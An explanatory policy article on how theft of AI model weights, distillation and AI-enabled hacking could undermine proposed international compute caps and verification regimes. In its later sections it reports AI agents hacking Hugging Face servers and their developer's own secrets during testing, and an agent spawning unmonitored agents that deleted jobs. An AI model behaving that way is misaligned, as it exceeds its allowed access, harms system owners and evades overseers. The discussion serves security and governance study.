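# AI Model Theft and the Enforceability of International Limits on AI

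## How would a treaty limit AI, and how would anyone check?

International limits on artificial intelligence are proposed agreements between states to keep AI development below a set threshold, such as an amount of computation, a number of chips or a level of ability. Researchers have drafted several in the past few years, but no such agreement is in force. Their main worry is that systems far more capable than people might escape human control, though the drafts also address AI-assisted weapons and a destabilising race between the great powers. Most of the drafts rely on the fact that building a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can find, count and monitor.

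The finished model, though, is a file, and someone who copies it from a laboratory gets the product of all that computation without ever owning the chips used to produce it. How much such a theft weakens a treaty depends on what the treaty restricts and how its inspectors check compliance.

### Weights, training and chips

A current AI model is a very large calculation that takes in text or images, multiplies and adds through many layers, and outputs a prediction. Its behavior depends on its weights, the numbers it multiplies by, and a leading model has hundreds of billions to trillions of them. A computer, rather than an engineer, sets the weights through training. It feeds the model some data, compares the prediction with what actually came next, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

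Developers usually train a model in two stages. Pre-training, the long first stage, starts from random weights and works through a large part of the public internet. Post-training starts from the resulting weights and includes fine-tuning, in which the model learns from a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training program strengthens the behavior that earned a good score. Inference is running the trained model to get answers or work from it, and it doesn't change the weights. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can skip pre-training and go straight to inference or to their own post-training.

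Training runs are usually measured by their total FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a chip. The totals are written as powers of ten, so 10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros and 10^25 is ten times as much. Chip speed is commonly measured against the H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia that performs 990 trillion operations a second on numbers in a 16-bit format. An H100-equivalent is that much speed from any combination of chips, so two chips at half the speed count as one.

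Training at the frontier takes thousands of chips. An H100 working in a coarser 8-bit format, which roughly doubles its top speed, performs a little under 10^15 FLOP per second if it sustains half of that higher speed in practice. A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy one such chip for about 3,200 years, so finishing in three months would take about 13,000 of them. The chips also have to exchange results constantly, since each handles only part of the work, so they normally sit close together, connected by very fast cables. Inference needs much less traffic between chips, a difference that treaty designers hope to exploit.

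### Four places to put a ceiling

A training-run cap forbids training runs above a set number of FLOP. A chip-stock cap limits how many AI chips a party may own or produce, which affects everything the party can do with chips, including inference. A possession limit forbids holding the weights of certain models, whoever trained them. A capability cap forbids models whose capabilities exceed a set level, as measured by tests.

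A cap on capabilities comes closest to what people actually fear. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would have preferred one in their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as a threat to human survival. They settled for a cap on FLOP, the number of calculations used in training, because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training has finished, and by then the forbidden model exists. A developer can estimate the FLOP total beforehand, and an inspector can check it. Arms control offers precedents for such stand-ins. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which left less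 room for dispute than a description of forbidden weapons would have.

FLOP is an imperfect measure of capability, however, because better methods produce more capable models from the same computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, three years from now 16 chips could do what takes 432 today. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Scher and colleagues therefore pair the cap on training with a ban on research into better general-purpose training methods. This is probably the most contentious part of their proposal, and they say that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

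### Diplomacy as of December 2026

Governments have adopted none of the four limits. The two governments that matter most, the United States and China, held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, even as President Trump publicly rejected guardrails, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. At the end of President Xi's state visit that month, both sides announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a standing dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official texts, which match closely except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where the Chinese State Council writes "AI". Trump prefers that phrase as a name for AI in general, so it does not mean that the talks concern only systems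 beyond human ability.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Their public positions still differed. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

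The most concrete result was a statement the next day by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted a week later that neither government had explained how this would work. Even a detailed plan for this would limit only how armies use AI, not the models that either country may build.

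The US did act on chips that week, but to compete with China. The Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent defended the American lead in AI as the best protection against dangerous Chinese models. Such export controls limit chips, but one side imposes them on the other, and neither accepts inspection of its own chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. At the start of the month their governments had a forum for talking about AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but no agreed limit on training, chips, weights or capabilities. These arrangements would be at most part of the first stage of the plan that Scher and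 colleagues propose, which opens with confidence-building and transparency.

### What one draft treaty would require

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would have the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. The two countries would form an Executive Council, which could add members later. A technical body would carry out inspections, and any council member could veto its decisions.

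The core is three FLOP thresholds. For each one, the table shows how long 16 H100s would take to reach it and how many H100s would reach it in 90 days. Scher and colleagues supply the times for 10^22 and 10^24. The other figures follow from their assumptions that the chips use the 8-bit format and run at half of top speed.

| Size of run | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s | H100s to finish in 90 days |
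|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Above this, states report the run in advance and inspectors must approve it | 7.3 days | 1 or 2 |
| 10^23 FLOP | Above this, a ban on post-training | 73 days | 13 |
| 10^24 FLOP | Above this, a ban on all training | 2 years | 130 |

Sixteen chips, each running at just under 10^15 FLOP per second, together perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second. At that rate, a training run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about two years.

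The draft would require any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power to be in a facility that its government has declared to the technical body and opened to inspection. Smaller clusters would be exempt. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. The limit is intended to let people with undeclared chips reach the 10^22 line, where models have so far looked harmless, but to make reaching 10^24 too slow to be practical.

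The ban on post-training fits this scheme less well. Someone could reach 10^23 FLOP in ten weeks on 16 H100s, which the draft doesn't require them to declare. Reaching 10^24 FLOP would be slow on 16 chips but quick on a hidden cluster of 130. Enforcing both caps therefore depends on inspectors finding quite small groups of chips.

Scher and colleagues deliberately set their upper limit on training compute low, to leave a margin for improvements in method. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and would have exceeded the limit. They pointed out that earlier treaties had also set limits below what the parties already possessed. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, navies scrapped dozens of capital ships. Other proposals set the threshold for a ban higher, some as high as 10^27 FLOP.

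The draft sets a separate limit for post-training because models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP already exist. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 of them in mid-2025, many with published weights, and concluded that no treaty could stop people from using those. A treaty might still stop people from improving them much, so the draft treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training and bans it above 10^23 FLOP. Training includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and almost anything else that changes the weights, but not prompting, which leaves them unchanged.

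A developer who wanted to train a model using between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would first provide the training code, access to the training data and an estimate of the total computation. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing, and the code could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during and after the run, and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

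The draft would also require states to account for their chips. They would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to locate every cluster above the limit and bring it into declared facilities. They would file a register of locations, quantities and serial numbers, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip would still be counted until the technical body had certified its destruction. To stop owners from splitting a large cluster into small ones on paper, the draft defines a cluster to include chips that share a site, chips with links faster than 25 gigabits a second, and chips that work together on one job.

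New chips would be entered in the same register at the factory. Few companies can make them, which makes this more practical. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print them. If inspectors could not monitor a plant, it would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also cap yearly production, so that no party could stockpile enough chips for a quick breakout, meaning it reaches the forbidden capability before others can react. The draft therefore goes partway toward capping chip stocks.

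Inside a declared facility, inspectors would have to distinguish permitted inference from forbidden training. They could use tamper-proof cameras, readings of power, heat and network traffic, and reruns of a sample of the operator's reported work. They could also limit the cabling between chips, because chips on slow connections can still serve a finished model to users but are impractical for large-scale training, at least with the methods of 2025. Where no method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. The nearest existing precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and over 23,000 seals.

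The scheme leaves inference largely unrestricted because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously have the ability to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by being run. They also wrote that once a model exists whose inference could do catastrophic harm, a treaty would have to control inference too, with much more invasive checks, and that these checks become harder the longer capabilities grow before anyone signs. The draft would therefore protect best if countries signed it early.

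### Three enforcement tasks, all of them about chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the draft with seven other proposals to see where enforcement would fail first. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, start from the principle that somebody must have control of any computing capacity large enough to break the agreement. They derive three tasks from this principle, each with its own test of success.

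Preventing escape means ensuring that no monitored facility breaks the agreement, so it concerns only chips that inspectors already watch. Cameras, inspectors and reruns of declared work all help. Koopmanschap and Barten think the problem is solvable because cutting power to the whole building is always available as a crude fallback.

To prevent uncontrolled acquisition, the parties would track new chips from the factory and ensure that all those that count toward a violation end up in monitored facilities. A blunter option is to halt production altogether, which is possible because so few plants can make advanced AI chips.

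Detecting hidden capacity is the hard task, because it succeeds only if inspectors find every undeclared cluster above the threshold. Governments cannot fall back on switching off a building they do not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this task to fail first as violations require less computing power, with detection becoming much less reliable below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. They note that inspectors who miss hidden clusters monitor only the capacity that parties choose to show.

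They acknowledge that their analysis covers specialised AI chips but not consumer graphics cards, assumes that each state properly carries out the controls on its own territory, and stops at detection, without considering what the other parties would do next. The division into three tasks is still a good guide to what treaty designers have been thinking about, and it makes it clear that every test of success refers to chips or the buildings that house them. The eight proposals contain 34 kinds of measure, from satellite surveillance to licences for developers. Two of the 34 audit declared training runs, which at least ties a model to the computation that made it, but none tracks who holds a copy of the model afterwards.

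Suppose an intruder copies the weights of a model from a declared facility. The training was legal, either because inspectors approved it or because it took place before the treaty. The theft moves no chips, so the register is no less accurate than before. If the thief runs the model on 16 H100s or fewer, no rule about chips applies. The thief must declare a larger cluster, and otherwise faces the same search as any other owner of hidden chips.

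The monitoring rules can even create more copies of a model's weights, because the technical body may request the final trained model from any run it oversees. It would then hold weights that had previously existed only at the developer's site. Inspectors may not carry storage devices or data out of the training facility, and the technical body must maintain "robust security practices", but the draft's article on training does not specify those practices.

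## How likely is it that a frontier model will be stolen?

A thief could take a model from its developer's own servers, from a cloud company that runs it for customers or, under the draft treaty described above, from inspectors who hold a copy. How hard this is depends mostly on who the thief is, so specialists grade a laboratory's security by which attackers it can stop. Their scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation.

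### RAND's five security levels

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from password cracking to bribery and armed break-ins, and the experts estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. Each security level (SL) is the protection a developer needs to stop one of those classes.

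| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
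| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption of weights while chips use them; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by those same agencies | A network with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone; eight layers |

The same government can appear in both of the last two rows, because RAND separates the standard operations that the top cyber powers can mount more than a hundred times a year from the handful they give top priority. The level of security a laboratory needs therefore depends partly on how badly some state wants its model. A treaty that worked might well increase the threat, because a government that could no longer train a better model would have a stronger reason to steal one.

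RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Developers sell access to their models over the internet, and Nevo and colleagues did not think off-the-shelf products could protect any internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. SL5 would keep the weights on an isolated network, except for the copies that serve customers. Those copies would need special hardware, which engineers still had to develop, that could run the model without ever releasing the weights. Developers would also have to make critical hardware and software themselves or buy them from extremely reliable suppliers, rethink how they build data centres, and guard the weights as the US government guards top-secret material. Some of this could take years. Nevo and colleagues expected developers to need help from the national security agencies, which have the most experience with attacks at this level. Work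 has begun on a detailed specification, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which reached its first revision in 2026.

The weights of frontier models fill terabytes, which helps the defender. At ten megabytes a second, copying two terabytes out of a building would take a little over two days. If hardware limited the outgoing connection to a hundred kilobytes a second, it would take about 230 days, giving the defender a fair chance of noticing. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work. They disagreed even more about defending against the most capable attackers. Some believed that SL3 would be enough against everyone, and others that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

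### What the laboratories say they can stop

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its position in the most detail. It keeps its stronger models under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is defined differently from RAND's SL3. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that ASL-3 should protect weights against most non-state attackers, including criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excluded from this claim state programs that target the company specifically, about ten non-state groups with state-like resources, and insiders who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. SL3 is supposed to stop disgruntled employees, so ASL-3 is the weaker standard against insiders.

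The exclusions still applied six months later. In August, Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet withstand sophisticated insiders or states with novel methods of attack, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post about the document on the security blog rud.is. The company listed ten controls, including limits on outgoing traffic and a rule that a second employee must approve access to weights, but redacted its caveats on six of them. It expected protecting the weights to get harder as it spread its models across more computing providers. It also noted that restricting legitimate access to a model's abilities makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

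Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the same document, objected that ASL-3 was no longer adequate because Anthropic now held an unreleased system, Model 2, that it would be extremely bad to lose. Anthropic already recommends stronger security to the industry. According to Mowshowitz's earlier post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, those recommendations name RAND's SL4 and call for protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic has promised to complete ambitious security research aimed at the best-resourced attackers by the time its models greatly speed up AI research.

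OpenAI requires stronger safeguards, both during development and before release, for a model that reaches its Critical capability threshold for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the company's Astra model had reached it. With the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By August, OpenAI had begun measures including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of weights, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). These measures all make theft harder, but outsiders cannot tell from a list of them which attackers they would stop.

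Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, uses RAND's own scale to recommend a security level for each dangerous capability, rising to roughly SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These levels are targets, so they don't show what the company's servers can withstand today.

Some outsiders doubt that laboratories meet even their narrower goals. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a model's weights are no safer than the companies whose computers hold them. Anthropic had committed itself to withstanding corporate espionage teams, but Claude runs on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the post concludes that Anthropic probably could not stop such a team at one of those companies. Whether or not that breached the commitment, the point about hosting applies to any developer that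 rents its computers, and it would apply to treaty inspectors if they kept copies of the weights.

### Thefts and leaks so far

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state or an outside hacker stealing a frontier model's weights. The two well-known losses were leaks that began with people who had received the weights legitimately. In 2023 Meta's LLaMA model appeared online soon after the company started sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed a leak, which its chief executive attributed to a customer's employee. RAND counts at least one of these, and arguably both, as irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time.

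Thieves have had more success stealing knowledge of how to train models. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, according to the US Justice Department. Ding had copied files about the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains its models. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into an internal OpenAI forum the year before and taken details about the design of the company's technology, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

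Knowledge of training methods is very hard to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that it is scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that some of it can be passed on in a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. But someone who steals a training method still has to train a model, using chips that a treaty would count.

Insiders differ from states mainly because they are already past the outer defences. RAND's experts disagreed about much else but generally agreed that insiders were a major risk. A state has more resources and patience, and it can also bribe, blackmail or plant an insider. RAND assumed that the state was foreign and working in secret, and warned that a company would find it much harder to protect its model where the local intelligence services use the state's domestic powers. This matters a good deal for a treaty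 between governments, because a government that wants to cheat might simply take the weights from a company on its own territory.

The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that states have not stolen a frontier model. RAND found that most advanced intruders go undetected for years, and many of its national security experts said the public never learned of the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew about. A state that stole a model would have strong reason to hide the theft, and the victim might not know about it.

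The risk of theft also accumulates over time. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 percent chance each year that some state steals a model from at least one laboratory. The chance of at least one theft is then 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent, over ten years and about 79 percent over thirty. At 10 percent a year, it is about 65 percent over ten years. The longer period matters because the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute might have to last for decades. The calculation assumes that each year is independent and that the odds stay fixed, but better security would lower them and better hacking tools would raise them.

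### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Laboratories routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. By its count, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and generated over 16 million exchanges. Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek again in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. The accusations and figures are Anthropic's own, and it competes with all three companies.

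The weights never leave the developer's servers. The copier sends questions, collects the answers, and trains a separate model to give similar ones. The answers show how the original responded to those questions, but they do not determine its weights, because many different sets of weights could give the same answers. They also contain little about how the original would handle other kinds of questions. The copier's model keeps its own size and design, which limit how much it can learn. If each of the 16 million exchanges ran to a thousand words, the text would total about 100 gigabytes, far less than the terabytes that a frontier model's weights take up. RAND lists a separate threat, model extraction, in which an attacker tries to recover the weights themselves from a model's answers. Its experts agreed that the feasibility of such AI-specific attacks was very uncertain.

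An imitation can still be valuable. According to rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and produces a real improvement in coding, hacking or biology. One of Anthropic's defences is to show users only summaries of Claude's reasoning, because the full reasoning would make good training material. Anthropic tested its defences by training other models on transcripts. The defences clearly reduced the gains in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic said the defences were not yet highly robust against someone trying to get around them.

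Someone with unauthorised access to a model can distil it without taking the weights. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms got hold of a key that let them use Anthropic's unreleased Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks, though they did not reach the weights. Mowshowitz thought the main worry was that someone had used the access for distillation.

Someone who copies a model by distillation would still have to train a model, using chips and FLOP that treaty inspectors could in principle count. Distillation therefore weakens capability caps more than training-run caps, which would still apply to the copier's own run.

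### AI models as hackers

A laboratory that can stop criminals but not states relies on criminals lacking a state's skills and staff. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) concludes that AI has collapsed the difference in labor and tools between state-sponsored operations and individual attackers. If so, more and more attackers will be able to mount attacks that ASL-3 is not meant to stop.

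The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far models can get in attacks on simulated company networks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking task that models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded that pace.

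AISI acknowledges that the simulated networks are easier targets than a well-protected company because they lack active defenders and defensive tools. A laboratory has staff who watch for intruders, so a model that completes all 32 steps might still fail to steal from one.

Models have also become better at finding flaws in real products. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests in which models looked for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39 percent of the challenges rated Hard, compared with 17 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any rated Elite.

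In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a security evaluation of internal research prototypes. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. Stored secrets are typically passwords and access keys rather than models, but RAND counts stolen credentials among the main ways to steal model weights. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

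OpenAI was slow to recognise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. It didn't find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July, after an internal alarm. It then shut down the model, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms*.

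The agents were in effect insiders, a category that RAND's scale limits to employees. Anthropic has had a milder incident. According to rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and the agent started others that ran without permission checks or monitoring. Staff found out only because one of the new agents deleted a large number of other jobs, probably by mistake. If it had copied something instead, there would have been no monitoring record to check. A laboratory that gives agents this kind of access has to protect its weights from those agents and from anyone who hijacks them.

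Defenders can use the same models. Anthropic held back Mythos's general release and launched Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use the model to secure critical software. But Anthropic itself expects attackers' abilities to grow faster than defences mature, and its own security is still not designed to stop the states most likely to want its models. On present evidence, whether such a state gets a frontier model probably depends more on its willingness to try than on the laboratory's ability to stop it.

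## Why might stolen weights defeat a limit on training?

A cap on training FLOP stands in for a cap on capability, on the assumption that nobody gets a very capable model without a very large training run. A thief gets one anyway. The argument that this defeats the cap has five steps:

1. Inspectors enforce a limit on training by counting the computation that each party spends on training.
2. A copy of a model's weights carries the whole result of that computation and costs the thief no FLOP.
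3. A thief can copy the weights without the owner or the inspectors noticing.
4. The thief can run the copy, and develop it further, on fewer chips than inspectors can find.
5. Therefore a party can hold a forbidden capability while everything it declares is true.

Treaty designers broadly propose to count computation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides inspectors' work into checking that declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared ones. Neither check would cover a stolen model running on a few chips, because its use is undeclared and too small to count as large-scale.

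Copying a model uses no training FLOP, almost by definition, because duplicating a file doesn't change the weights. It is less certain that copying can go unnoticed. Skilled intruders often stay hidden for years, but they still have to get terabytes of data out of the building. The argument is most likely to fail on its claim about chips, because running a model, improving it and hiding the hardware are separate problems.

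The argument also depends on somebody having already trained the model. If everyone had obeyed a cap since before any dangerous model existed, there would be nothing dangerous to steal. A model above the cap could date from before the treaty, come from a country that never joined, or be an authorised exception. Scher and colleagues would let their technical body approve larger runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

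Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that somebody must control any computing capacity large enough to break the agreement. Over the years, better training methods and hardware reduce the capacity needed to break it. A theft would reduce it at once, though only for the thief, from the number of chips needed to train the model to the number needed to run it.

### A reference case

A laboratory might train a one-trillion-parameter model with 10^26 FLOP, 100 times the draft's cap on new runs, shortly before a treaty took effect. The owner could keep running the model under monitoring.

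Proposals differ on whether a laboratory could train another model of this size. Of those that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one bans training runs above 10^25 FLOP, while two others require a licence above 10^25 and ban only runs above 10^27. Under those two, laboratories could keep producing models like this one with a licence, so a higher cap leaves more models that could be stolen.

| How a party gets the model | Its training FLOP | Time needed |
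|---|---|---|
| Trains it on 10,000 H100s | 10^26 | 117 days |
| Trains it on 1,000 H100s | 10^26 | 3.2 years |
| Trains it on 16 H100s | 10^26 | 200 years |
| Copies the weights | 0 | 2.3 days |

The training times use the chip speed the draft assumes. The last row assumes that the weights take up two bytes each, or two terabytes in all, and that the thief copies them out at ten megabytes a second. It doesn't include the time the thief spends getting in, which could be months.

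Training this model on 16 H100s, the most that the draft allows without a declaration, would take two centuries. Someone who already has the weights can skip the training, although 16 chips may not be enough to run the model well.

### What "unenforceable" could mean

Someone who calls a treaty unenforceable may mean that a party will breach it, that a breach will go undetected, or that the treaty will not achieve its purpose.

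A treaty can achieve much of its purpose despite exceptions. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is generally credited with limiting the number of nuclear-armed states, even though India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining it and North Korea, a former member, also built them. Scher and colleagues think a treaty on superintelligence could not allow even one such exception. But a theft might not count as a breach, since a party that ran the stolen model on 16 H100s or fewer would break none of the rules that inspectors check.

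How much a hidden breach matters depends partly on how much doubt the parties can tolerate. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in War on the Rocks, describes the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers reflected a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not a technical calculation. The treaty the two sides signed that year left out underground tests. More inspections would have reduced the doubt about tests, but inspecting declared data centres more often would do little to show whether a party holds stolen weights.

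Secrecy also limits what a thief can do with a stolen model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that outsiders can probably estimate how capable a widely deployed AI system is by using it or watching its effect on the economy. They think a system that a government used only internally would be much harder to judge. So a thief who wanted to stay hidden would have to give up most of the model's commercial value and keep it for uses such as research, hacking or intelligence work, which are also the uses that worry treaty designers most.

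Whether stolen weights defeat a limit on training depends on the limit's purpose. If the aim is to keep a dangerous ability from spreading, the treaty fails as soon as the thief has a copy. If the aim is to prevent superintelligence, the theft does no immediate damage, because the best model in the world is no better than before. The damage comes later, if the thief improves the copy or uses it for AI research. Daley considers a more modest agreement, under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance so that neither could surprise the other. A theft would defeat that purpose directly, because a country could suddenly reach its rival's level without a training run to declare.

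### Would states still want to sign?

Theft could also give the leading country less reason to join a treaty in the first place. Suppose that the leader releases a better model every year and that its rival needs a year to steal each one. In an open race, the rival is always a year behind. Under a cap, the leader stops, the rival catches up with a single theft, and the two stay level from then on. The leader has given up its advantage in exchange for the rival's promise not to train large models, which the rival no longer needs to do. The leader also cannot easily check whether a theft has happened, so it may suspect one and start breaking the cap.

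But the same cap stops the supply of better models to steal. After three years of racing in this example, the rival would hold a model two years better than the best one available at the start. After three years under a cap that both sides obeyed, it would hold at most the best model that existed at the start. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) makes the underlying point that authorities could prevent dangerous models from spreading by preventing anyone from training them.

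Some writers treat leaks as a reason to slow down. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that protecting AI development from a hostile state is so hard that a country racing ahead would soon lose its secrets, and its rival would catch up in technique. On this view, a leader that signs an agreement gives up less than it appears to, because it was already losing its lead. The article uses this point to defend placing American and Chinese inspectors in each other's laboratories. *America First*, a newsletter post, raises the possibility that the United States could slow AI progress without any agreement. If Chinese developers mainly follow American models, slowing American development might slow everyone.

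Better security, however, might encourage racing. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that easy theft makes winning a race less valuable, because rivals soon catch up, and makes losing less bad. Securing the weights would therefore raise the stakes. The post presents this only as a plausible effect and does not argue that better security would be harmful overall. Scher and Thiergart raise the related possibility that the United States might not need an international agreement, at least in the short term, if strong export controls and very strong protection of weights preserved its lead.

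Whether the leading country would accept a cap on training depends mainly on whether it fears its rival or the technology more. A government that mainly fears its rival will object that a cap would erase a one-year lead, which could be a serious loss if AI systems are already accelerating AI research. One that mainly fears the next generation of models will welcome a cap, because if laboratories are insecure, every new model will probably end up in several countries' hands. Daley thinks an agreement on mutual warning is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last, and easy theft makes leads shorter. He also warns that "verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint". The incentive to reject a cap therefore seems weaker than it first looks, because theft would erode much of the lead anyway, but the remainder may be what matters.

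### What verification researchers concede

The people who design these treaties have acknowledged much of the difficulty, usually while discussing something else. Scher and colleagues warn that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, "governance must apply controls to both inference and training". Their warning also covers an AI that could do a substantial share of AI research, because it might find more efficient algorithms and so make up for restrictions on chips. A cap on training would therefore not be enough if such a model already existed when the treaty began.

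That condition may be closer to being met than it was when they wrote. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI's GPT-6 will drastically speed up AI research, and favours destroying its weights as part of any pause. This is the judgment of one writer, who admits to relying on gut instinct.

Scher and Thiergart make the other concession. They list strong security for model weights among the measures that governments would have to start work on early, commenting that "this may be the only chance to monitor inference". They reason that to check how people use a model, inspectors must know about every running copy and apply the same oversight to each one. Keeping the weights in a few closely watched data centres makes this possible, but a single missing copy would prevent it. The security would also have to hold against the country operating the data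 centre. They estimated that developing such protection would take one to five years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026), a newer version of the work, still holds that monitoring every copy may be doable if developers can secure the weights from theft in a small number of data centres.

If a dangerous model exists, the treaty has to control inference, which depends on nobody having stolen the weights. RAND judged in 2024 that no laboratory could yet stop the most determined states from stealing them. A treaty signed after such a model exists would depend on the laboratories' security as much as on its own inspectors.

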